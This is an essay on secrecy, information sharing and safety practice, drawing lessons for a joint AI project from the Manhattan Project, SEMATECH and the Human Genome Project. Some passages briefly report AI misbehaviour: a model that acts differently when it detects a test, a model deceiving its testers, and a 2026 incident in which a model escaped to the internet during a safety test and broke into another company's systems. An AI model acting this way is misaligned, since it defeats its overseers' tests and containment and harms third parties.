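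Two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much material could safely collect in one place, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that Segrè had underestimated the danger, having noticed a stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. On Oppenheimer's advice, he added that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew everything relevant. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes.

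The simple, immediate remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes further apart. But because staff now understood the reasons, they also set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant that would handle the purified uranium so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. When Feynman returned to check the drawings, he pointed at a symbol he did not recognise and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. It was a lucky guess, and the engineers found a fault they had missed.

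Feynman told this story three decades later and clearly enjoyed telling it, so he may have embellished the dialogue. But the physics is sound. Less than a kilogram of uranium-235 in water can sustain a chain reaction, compared with about 50 kilograms as a bare metal sphere. In 1958, when the hazard was well understood, uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge and exposed eight workers to radiation.

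The most worrying part is that the danger came to light because Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge about faulty measurements. If the chemists had been getting them right, he might have had no reason to go, and the people who understood the hazard would have stayed in New Mexico, away from the people handling the uranium in Tennessee. A joint AI project could make the same mistake if one team discovered that a model behaved differently when it detected a test, but security rules stopped them from telling the team deploying the model.

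### What Congress and the President did not hear

After the war, Groves said that one aim of his security policy had been to keep knowledge of the work from people who might interfere with it, including Congress. By the summer of 1944, officials had briefed seven of its 531 members, all party leaders or senators who dealt with military spending. A few more learned about the project in 1945. The rest voted for money that the Army had placed under vague budget headings.

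In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was leading a committee that investigated waste in war production. When its staff began asking about the plant at Hanford, Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him and Truman agreed to drop the inquiry. He did not get a full briefing on the bomb until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became President and less than four months before the Army used it on Hiroshima. The war probably did require that few people know about the bomb, but the secrecy kept Truman's committee from examining the project's spending and later left him little time to decide whether to use the weapon.

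Scientists on the Manhattan Project had little chance to advise on policy. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved policy decisions for a small committee of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, since the scientists had thought about the consequences longer than the politicians had. He suggests that the government could have asked the scientists for written advice while making clear that it was not bound to follow it.

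In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, signed what became known as the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control much harder, and they proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson's staff told him Stimson was away, and he had to leave it with them. There is no good evidence that Stimson or President Truman ever read it.

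The committee advising on the bomb's use did consider a demonstration. It asked four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, to look for a way to convince Japan without killing anyone, and they reluctantly concluded that they could not find one. But all four held senior posts in the project, so this advice came from within its chain of command. The Army kept the Franck Report secret until 1946.

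In July Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and 69 colleagues signed a petition to Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to consider the risk of an arms race before deciding. Truman never saw it. Ord says that James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, stood in the way. The Army's correspondence suggests instead that the petition stalled in the official channels Szilard had sent it through. Groves held it until 1 August, and Stimson's office then filed it. Ord also says that Groves took action against Szilard and fired many of the signers.

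The petition might well have made no difference, because Truman's advisers had largely settled the question by then. Still, the signatories had no lawful alternative if their superiors held it back. They could not go to a newspaper or to a congressman who was not supposed to know the project existed.

### Secrets kept for fear of lawsuits

In 1994 President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to find out what government researchers had done to people during the Cold War. Its report, published in October 1995, described how doctors had injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. The doctors wanted to learn how quickly the body excretes plutonium so that they could set safe limits for Manhattan Project workers. The committee found almost no evidence that the doctors had told the patients what they were doing.

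During the war, the doctors had some excuse on security grounds, since even the word "plutonium" was secret. That excuse largely disappeared in August 1945, when the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described how to make plutonium. But in April 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project's work, wrote that any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" should be withheld and marked secret. The committee concluded that officials had withheld information to avoid embarrassment and legal liability as well as to protect national security.

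This was worse than what happened at Oak Ridge. The colonel there was protecting facts that would have helped a foreign bomb programme, and he gave way when he heard the safety argument. The official in 1947 used the same classification stamp to protect his employer, so nobody without access to the files could have told the two kinds of secret apart.

### How quickly the secrets leaked

In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, Britain's study of whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The report was about two months old, and most American bomb scientists may not yet have seen its results, because the head of the American programme had filed his copy away. In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb. By October 1945 they had a detailed description of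 the implosion design. One Soviet estimate put the total material from spies at 10,000 typed pages.

Ord concludes that key ideas leaked "roughly 2 months to 2 years after the breakthrough". This range is a rough guide, because the delay depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. The MAUD report fits the lower figure. Plutonium fits the upper figure if the breakthrough was its first isolation, by American chemists in early 1941. But their colleagues had predicted on paper in May 1940 that it would work in a bomb, and the delay from that date was almost three years.

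Ord argues that AI developers have to work on safety alongside capabilities, rather than leaving it until just before their systems reach general intelligence, as some people have suggested. If rivals learn the main ideas within two years even when security is as tight as at Los Alamos, a leader that waits will have very little time for safety work. He grants that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including spy networks it had built before the war and many Western sympathisers, but he still expects spying to work well in future.

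Compartmentalisation did not stop the most useful spies. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist, and Theodore Hall worked at Los Alamos, where open discussion may have helped them. David Greenglass was only a machinist there, but he passed on details of the explosive lenses he helped to make. George Koval was a radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge, a job that took him into many parts of the site. Safety staff need to see more of a project than most of their colleagues, which makes their posts attractive to spies.

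Secrecy could itself give information away. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because well-known names had stopped appearing in the journals. After the war, they compared two editions of the Smyth Report, noticed that the second left out a sentence about a problem that can shut a reactor down, and inferred that the problem was important.

Secrecy had some success against Germany. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, decided that it would not work in a reactor and depended on scarce heavy water instead. Szilard had persuaded Fermi not to publish results that would have exposed the error. But Soviet physicists published the correct answer in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed, so luck played a large part too.

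Better security could have delayed the Soviet bomb by only a fairly short time. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists one or two years, so perfect security might have pushed their first test from 1949 to 1950 or 1951. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds them divided about secrecy. One credits Szilard's secrecy campaign with limited or ambiguous success, while another argues that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that rivals would need to cooperate.

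### Would one AI project be easier to secure?

Ord's estimate is about ideas, but the theft of model weights would do more immediate damage. Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the bomb, but Soviet engineers still needed almost four years to produce the plutonium and build one. A spy who copied a model's weights would need only enough computing power to run the model.

According to Forethought, merging the labs might help because a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to guard, more money for security than any one lab, and probably access to the government's best protection. Suppose a foreign agency has an independent 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of three separate labs. Its chance of getting at least one set is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A merged project would therefore reduce the chance of a theft as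 long as its own yearly risk stayed below 27 per cent, which is more than twice the risk at each separate lab.

But a merged project with the country's best researchers and most of its computing power would be a much more valuable target, and rival governments would probably attack it harder and sooner, perhaps before its defences were ready. Every extra employee or building also gives a spy another way in, so a project larger than all the separate labs combined could be harder to defend than they are. Insiders are already a problem. *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, mentions a man arrested for stealing AI code from Google.

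Los Alamos was an early example of the risk of keeping all the secrets in one place. After the war, one official got tired of walking to the guarded library and kept copies of all its documents in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed that the official had used a mathematical constant as the combination, tried the digits of *e*, and opened all nine cabinets with them.

Forethought finds it unclear whether a merger would make theft less likely overall. It expects a merger to help more against weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, who could not break into a well-guarded project however much they wanted to. China has the skill to keep trying, and a merger would give it more reason to. This weakens the security case for a merger, because China is the main concern in proposals for a national project.

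### The secret review of AI models in 2026

The United States has no joint project, but it already conducts part of its AI oversight in secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

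There are sensible reasons to keep the tests secret. A good hacking test may contain flaws in real software that nobody has fixed yet, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model on the answers. But secrecy also limits who can check the results. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised developers that their staff may need security clearances to take part. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

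The public also lost an existing source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had been publishing reports on the models it reviewed. In June, administration officials told it to pause the reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal.

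The order also called for a framework setting out how the voluntary reviews would work. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and briefed companies the next day, but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

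OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the briefing. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) summarised reports that the framework applied to closed models that were "state-of-the-art" and posed national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither term had a clear definition. The framework also seemed to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Smaller labs and open-weight developers feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval, and some did not know whether they could submit a model. Semafor pointed out in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that a company that was not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

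People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have made similar complaints about this secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result. The Center for American Progress argued from the left, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that the framework was voluntary in name only. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from both sides was asking the White House to publish the framework. Developers had reason to worry about unwritten rules because the administration had recently ordered the shutdown of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The Atlantic Council complained in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that the administration had used criteria the public had never seen.

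Some of the hidden terms may be good. Nolan reports that models under review are supposed to stay in high-security environments that log every access, and that even the developer's staff would have limited access. If so, the framework might help protect weights and also restrict a company's use of a powerful model before release, which outsiders have had little power to do. But nobody outside the process can check whether companies follow these terms, and publishing them would not help a spy steal anything. It is less clear whether the exact threshold for a covered model should be published, because a developer that knew it might adjust a model to score just below it.

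### Guarding the weights without hiding the hazards

It should be easier for a project to protect weights without hiding hazards than it would have been for Groves to do the same with the bomb, because weights are files and hardly anyone needs a copy. Most researchers can test a model through a controlled connection, and those who study its internal workings can use machines inside the secure site. Fuchs, by contrast, had to understand implosion to do his job, and physical security could not keep him from remembering it.

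Most hazard reports would be of little use to someone trying to steal a model. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had got onto the internet during a safety test and broken into another company's systems. Irregular, the firm running the test, had set up the environment wrongly. Nolan reports that Irregular called it the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. The companies could disclose these failures, and other labs could check their own tests, without anyone sharing model weights. Under strict compartmentalisation, each lab might have discovered the problem only through its own accident.

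The two kinds of secret sometimes overlap. A full explanation of why a model learned to deceive its testers could reveal valuable training methods, and a detailed account of a break-in could teach others to repeat it. Feynman's lecture at Oak Ridge raised the same problem, because the behaviour of neutrons in water mattered to both safety and bomb design. The colonel dealt with it by telling more people inside the project. An AI project could likewise give its own staff and cleared inspectors the full account, and publish a shorter one without the sensitive details.

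Telling more staff would make the work safer, but it would not provide oversight. Congress, for example, learned nothing from Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge. The project's overseers would need the full reports too. Their access would matter more after a merger because, as Forethought points out, fewer independent experts would be left with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing.

A project's leaders are badly placed to decide which secrets protect security and which only protect the project from embarrassment or lawsuits. They have the most to lose from an embarrassing report, and the 1947 memorandum shows how easily an official can treat the threat of a lawsuit as a matter of security. An outside body with the power to release documents, along with protected channels for staff who disagree, would make it harder to misuse secrecy in this way. The June 2026 order created no such body and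 left the agencies that run the classified tests to decide how much of the results to share with developers and researchers.

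## How partners and rivals share technical knowledge

Companies in a consortium still compete outside it, so each has a reason to learn from the others while withholding what it knows. Suppose two chip makers each know how to fix a different fault, and each fault ruins 5 per cent of the chips in any factory that has not fixed it. If both explain their fixes, both factories improve. If only one does, it helps a competitor cut its prices and learns nothing in return. Neither can easily tell what the other is withholding, so both tend to stay quiet, and each keeps losing chips that the other's fix would save.

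### How SEMATECH's members began to talk

SEMATECH's members were at first reluctant to share information with each other. William Spencer, the consortium's second chief executive, remembered an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet", according to the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. SEMATECH dealt with this reluctance partly by finding information that members lost very little by sharing.

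One method CSIS describes is "blind benchmarking". Members supplied about 50 measures of their performance and saw everyone's figures with the names removed, so each company could recognise only its own. One member discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other and used the figures to get a lower rate from its power company. Others found they were behind their competitors on measures they had thought were fine. A company could learn from the figures that it had a problem, but not how others had avoided it.

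People had to meet to share the methods themselves. Before SEMATECH, manufacturing staff from different chip companies had no forum for comparing notes. By the early 1990s the consortium was holding more than 200 technical meetings a year, which engineers from the federal laboratories and universities also attended. Members often found that they were "protecting similar trade secrets", according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). A company loses nothing by sharing a secret that its competitors already have, but it can't find out that they have it until one of them discloses it. Members also told each other which fixes had failed, so that others didn't have to try them.

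Assignees brought their companies' best practices to SEMATECH, which adopted many of them, and had to get the results back to the member firms. Many were senior engineers whose colleagues trusted them, so they could persuade a factory to change its methods when a written report might not have been enough. Spencer thought companies had to reward returning engineers with a promotion or a bonus, because competitors would otherwise hire them. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who went home between June 1990 and May 1991, and 14 of them rated their time at SEMATECH as valuable or very valuable.

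Most of this evidence consists of participants' opinions, and nobody measured how much the sharing improved the factories. A common competitor in Japan also helped, as did the members' ability to keep their chip designs, which won them customers, out of the discussion.

### The genome project's daily release

The Human Genome Project went much further by giving its results to everyone. Its laboratories were sequencing human DNA, which means working out the order of its chemical letters. They competed for grants and scientific credit, and biologists normally released such data only when they published a paper. From 1992 the project's American funders required release within six months. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the heads of the largest laboratories agreed to post new sequence data online within 24 hours.

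*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of releasing DNA data daily to biologists who studied a nematode worm and had been sharing unpublished data since the 1970s. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, argued for doing the same with human DNA. Daily release let laboratories check the quality of one another's work and see who was doing what. Journals were far too slow for either purpose. Supporters of daily release also hoped to keep companies from patenting genes.

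Some scientists objected that early data would contain errors, or that others would use it to publish before the scientists who had produced it. The project's leaders revised the rules several times between 1998 and 2003 to protect the producers' credit. Germany, Japan and France had policies meant to help companies profit from publicly funded research. They had to make exceptions to stay in the project, because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were paying for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. A laboratory that withheld data could expect it to count against its next grant application.

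### What the contest with Celera did

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project was then aiming for 2005. Celera planned to sell access to its data and to file preliminary patent applications on more than 6,000 genes, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

The public project responded by moving its finishing date to 2003. It also decided to publish a rougher draft before the near-perfect sequence it was aiming for, so that most of the genome would be in the public domain as soon as possible. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project carried on and declared the work complete in April 2003.

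The contest was lopsided because Celera could use everything the public laboratories posted, and it combined their data with its own. It let academics see its draft free for non-commercial research but did not let them redistribute it. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product that used the data had to negotiate a licence. The companies paid even though they knew the public project would release the same genes within two years because, according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it."

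In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams measured how these restrictions affected later research. Celera was first to sequence 1,682 (about 6 per cent) of the 27,882 genes in her data, and it controlled them until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. For each gene, she counted the papers linking it to a human trait or disease and checked whether anyone was offering a diagnostic test for it by 2009.

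Williams first compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 papers each and the others had 2.1. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others. But some public laboratories had started with genes of known medical importance, so the ones left for Celera may have been less interesting. When she adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the shortfall was 20 to 30 per cent.

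To address this problem more directly, she followed the same genes over time. Research on Celera's genes picked up when the company lost control of them, which should not have happened if the genes were simply less interesting to researchers. Celera's control was associated with about 0.11 fewer papers per gene each year, a shortfall equal to 45 per cent of the average.

Her last test covered only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The earlier scientific literature did not predict which genes would come first, so which ones Celera controlled for an extra year was close to random. Scientists were soon publishing similar numbers of papers each year on the two groups, but in 2009, when her data end, they still knew less about the genes Celera had held for longer. Her results were consistent with scientists losing a year of research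 for each extra year of control and never making it up.

Celera's mild restrictions had a surprisingly large effect. Academics could read the data for free, and everyone knew the restrictions would soon end. Williams suspects that the problem was negotiating licences. A company that developed a test before negotiating had already spent its money, so Celera could ask for a large share of the profits.

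Her estimates compare what happened with a world in which Celera did the same work and gave it away. They do not show that science would have been better off without Celera, which might never have started if it could not charge. A rough calculation suggests that the contest helped research overall. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or some 2,300 gene-years in total. Even if each gene-year set research on a gene back by a full year, Celera would have made up for it by bringing the whole genome forward by a single month. This calculation treats every gene as equally valuable, and better machines would have sped up the public project in any case. But the finishing date moved forward by two years, so Celera would have made up for the delays even if it caused only a small part of that change.

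The public project kept Celera from controlling access to the genome sequence for long. Without it, Celera's customers would have had no public version to wait for, and the company could have charged what it liked for much longer.

### Three kinds of AI knowledge

Publishing a better way to train a frontier model may be riskier than publishing a DNA sequence, which is fairly harmless. When deciding what to share, AI labs should distinguish between methods that raise capability, methods that make models safer, and reports of failures.

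Labs guard methods that raise capability, such as ways of choosing training data or of teaching a model to work through long tasks, for the same competitive reason that SEMATECH's members guarded their chip designs. Publishing these methods would also carry a public risk, because they would help every developer in the world, including careless ones. The Bermuda rule of prompt public release would therefore be a bad model for sharing them.

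Safety methods include tests for deception and filters that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A lab usually gains when its competitors use them, because a disaster at one company would anger customers and lead to new laws across the industry. But a method developed for safety can later make models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as safety research. It later became one of the main techniques that made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

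Reports of failures are the easiest of the three to share. Meta and Anthropic could disclose their testing accidents in 2026 without giving away any model weights, but fear of embarrassment or lawsuits can still stop a lab from reporting failures. The institute that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident addresses a similar reluctance by circulating reports confidentially among its members.

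### What the labs share and withhold

The labs have become more guarded about capability methods. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The minimum wait for these papers is therefore as long as the maximum time American funders let genome laboratories withhold data before the Bermuda Principles. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

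*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added some secretive companies, so the drop overstates how much any one developer changed. But some companies had clearly stopped publishing information they used to publish. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people used their models.

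Capability methods still spread between labs because researchers change jobs. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures that Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. An engineer who moves can't take files, but she knows which experiments worked and which didn't. SEMATECH's assignees spread knowledge in much the same way, but they later returned to their employers with what they had learned. A lab that loses a researcher gets nothing in return, which may be one reason it tells its remaining staff less.

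The labs are more willing to cooperate on safety methods. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, relaxed some safeguards so that the tests would work, and published the results. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were worse than its own o3 and o4-mini models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. In tests of how often models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often but made up more answers. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because it knew its own models far better and had adapted the tests only slightly.

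Those models are now well out of date, and the method is more interesting than the scores. Each lab learned how its models behaved in situations its own staff had not set up, without having to explain how it trained them. But both tested only models that were already on sale, so a bad result could not have delayed a release. Anthropic has since open-sourced one of its testing tools, Petri, which uses AI agents to build test situations for other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*.

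In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information about dangers such as loss of control. The three companies' main public plan is a standards body that would test powerful models before release, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Such a body would help establish common testing more than it would help the companies share methods.

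AI companies share information about failures and threats mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the three types it covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at acting without human direction. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security.

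A list of jailbreaks teaches a competitor little about training a better model, even though nobody can stop its engineers from remembering what they read. Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive because it shows competitors how far a lab has got. In one well-known model of an AI race, teams that know each other's progress take more risks.

The Frontier Model Forum says that its members have shared collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, and that this has led to real improvements. This may well be true, but its progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, does not give the number of warnings or describe any case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a lab discloses its own embarrassing accidents or mostly passes on news about attackers. SEMATECH's members also met in private, but federal auditors could interview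 them and report to Congress.

Common enemies seem to make sharing easier, as they did for the chip makers. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to steal their technology, according to the think tank FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Reporting attempted theft does not require a company to admit a mistake of its own. By contrast, former DeepMind researchers said the lab had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, summarising a Financial Times report).

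The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents to a government. It argues that companies will say less if they have to tell a regulator about any problem they share with each other, and that near misses are better reported voluntarily. This argument has some merit, since SEMATECH's engineers would hardly have described their failed fixes if doing so had created legal risk. But near misses are often the best evidence available to an overseer, and under this arrangement the companies would decide which ones the overseer hears about. A regulator could instead receive reports of near misses without the company's name, or promise not to fine a company on the basis of a prompt report.

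Blind benchmarking might also help. Labs could compare how often their models try to deceive a tester, or how long staff take to fix a serious flaw, without revealing which lab did worst. But the Forum has only six members, compared with SEMATECH's fourteen, so people who know the industry could probably guess. The labs would also have to agree on how to measure these things, which is harder for deception than for electricity costs.

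### Would a merged project publish less?

A merger would probably improve sharing inside the project. Researchers who now work for competitors would have one employer and could compare failed experiments without helping a rival win their customers. But if the labs only lent their staff and went on selling competing products, those staff would still have good reason to withhold results from each other. Even after a full merger, compartmentalisation could limit sharing between teams.

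OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered unusual situations, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing. Labs that have worked separately are more likely to notice different things. A merged project with a single testing department would lose this benefit unless two teams designed their tests independently and compared results only afterwards.

People outside the project would probably learn less. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023, and within two years DeepMind was delaying papers it considered strategic, Mora reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. This is weak evidence that merging caused the change, because Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and did not want to help it. A national project would have no American competitor to fear, but it would still have China, and officials worried about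 spies are seldom more willing to publish than executives concerned about customers.

A merger would also remove one reason labs now publish, which is to attract and keep researchers. Researchers like to see their work in print, and Zeki's analysts think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive to them. Today they can move to a more open lab. If the country had only one place to do frontier research, its managers would not have to worry about losing researchers this way.

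The Human Genome Project's laboratories released their results to everyone because their funders insisted on it, whereas SEMATECH shared knowledge mainly with companies that paid. A government funding a joint AI project could similarly require it to publish safety methods and reports of failures, with a short delay for reports that would help an attacker, while keeping capability methods within the project. Foreign labs would get the safety methods for free, which is mostly an advantage because Americans would also be in danger if a Chinese lab lost control of its model.

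Getting the AI labs to agree would be harder than getting the genome scientists to agree in Bermuda. The genome scientists adopted their rule just as they were turning from mapping human DNA to sequencing it, when no laboratory had much unpublished human sequence to protect. The AI labs would arrive with years of unpublished results and, in some cases, failures they have never disclosed. The government would have the most influence before it paid, as DARPA did with SEMATECH, so it would need to settle the rule then, including whether it covered the labs' existing unpublished work.

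## Safety practice inside a single large programme

Supporters of a joint AI project expect its leaders to take more care because no American rival could overtake them while they waited. Several past programmes had no domestic rival, and their safety records range from excellent to terrible. The programmes differed mainly in who could refuse to go ahead and what that person would lose by refusing.

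### DuPont's spare tubes at Hanford

The first large reactor at Hanford was a block of graphite with horizontal tubes that held uranium and carried river water to cool it. The physicist Eugene Wigner's group in Chicago designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes. Alvin Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, explained that this number came from a uranium shortage. In the spring of 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had told him and Wigner to manage with 200 tons. DuPont, which built the reactor, increased the number of tubes to 2,004.

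Dale Babcock, a DuPont scientist, described the decision in an account published by the Nuclear Museum. He and George Graves, an engineer, told the company's manufacturing director that the reactor would quite probably fail to reach its planned 250 megawatts. They had to act quickly because the shield blocks through which workers would insert the fuel were about to leave for Hanford. DuPont could still make the change, and Babcock thought the delay acceptable. Wigner wanted plutonium as quickly as possible and thought the company unnecessarily slow, though in his memoirs he regretted the criticism.

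Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the extra tubes. One witness told Weinberg that the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested them, while another said that Graves made the decision. The letter Weinberg was answering, published under the same title in Physics Today, credits a different DuPont engineer and adds that a one-third margin was normal in chemical engineering. These accounts can all be partly true, since a company that routinely built plants with spare capacity would have needed little persuading to add the tubes.

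B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and stopped the next day. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the loss of power and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*. Splitting uranium produces a form of iodine that decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. As the xenon built up, too few neutrons remained to keep the chain reaction going. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again, but it then failed in the same way. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that something like this might happen, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, but earlier reactors had run at too little power for anyone to see it.

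Fuel in the extra tubes supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Steady running needed about 1,950 tubes, according to the letter in Physics Today, so the reactor used nearly all its margin. The letter's writer thought that, with shielding ten feet thick, a reactor without the spare tubes would have been useless. Some scientists had complained about DuPont's "excessive caution", according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

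DuPont's spare tubes are a slightly awkward example of good safety practice, because they protected plutonium production more than people. A reactor that shuts itself down is not dangerous. DuPont could therefore defend the tubes as serving the Army's goal, which is easier than defending a precaution that only slows the work. The company also had little to lose by being careful, because it worked for a one-dollar fee and did not depend on pleasing the Army.

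### Hand-run experiments at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, physicists needed to know how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. When *k* is just above 1, the reaction grows slowly enough for people to respond, because a small share of the neutrons are released late. When *k* is a little higher, the reaction no longer needs those late neutrons to grow, and it grows within a tiny fraction of a second.

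An experimenter could approach the danger point without crossing it. Neutrons from a small source set off fissions in the material, which release more neutrons, and the total rises by a factor of

M = 1 / (1 − k)

When *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is 0.9, the material multiplies the neutrons tenfold, and at 0.99 a hundredfold. Experimenters counted neutrons after each addition and plotted 1/M, where M is this multiplication. 1/M falls to zero when *k* reaches 1. Suppose the additions were bricks of reflector, a dense material that bounces escaping neutrons back and raises *k* without more plutonium. If 1/M was 0.5 with ten bricks and 0.25 with fifteen, a straight line through those points would reach zero at twenty.

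On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. His counters showed that the next brick would take the reaction past the danger point. As he pulled it away, it slipped and fell onto the pile. He pushed it off at once but had already received a fatal dose of radiation, and he died 28 days later. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) quotes Otto Frisch, the physicist who had led the group, as saying that Daghlian broke the rules by working alone at night and did not know how slippery the bricks were.

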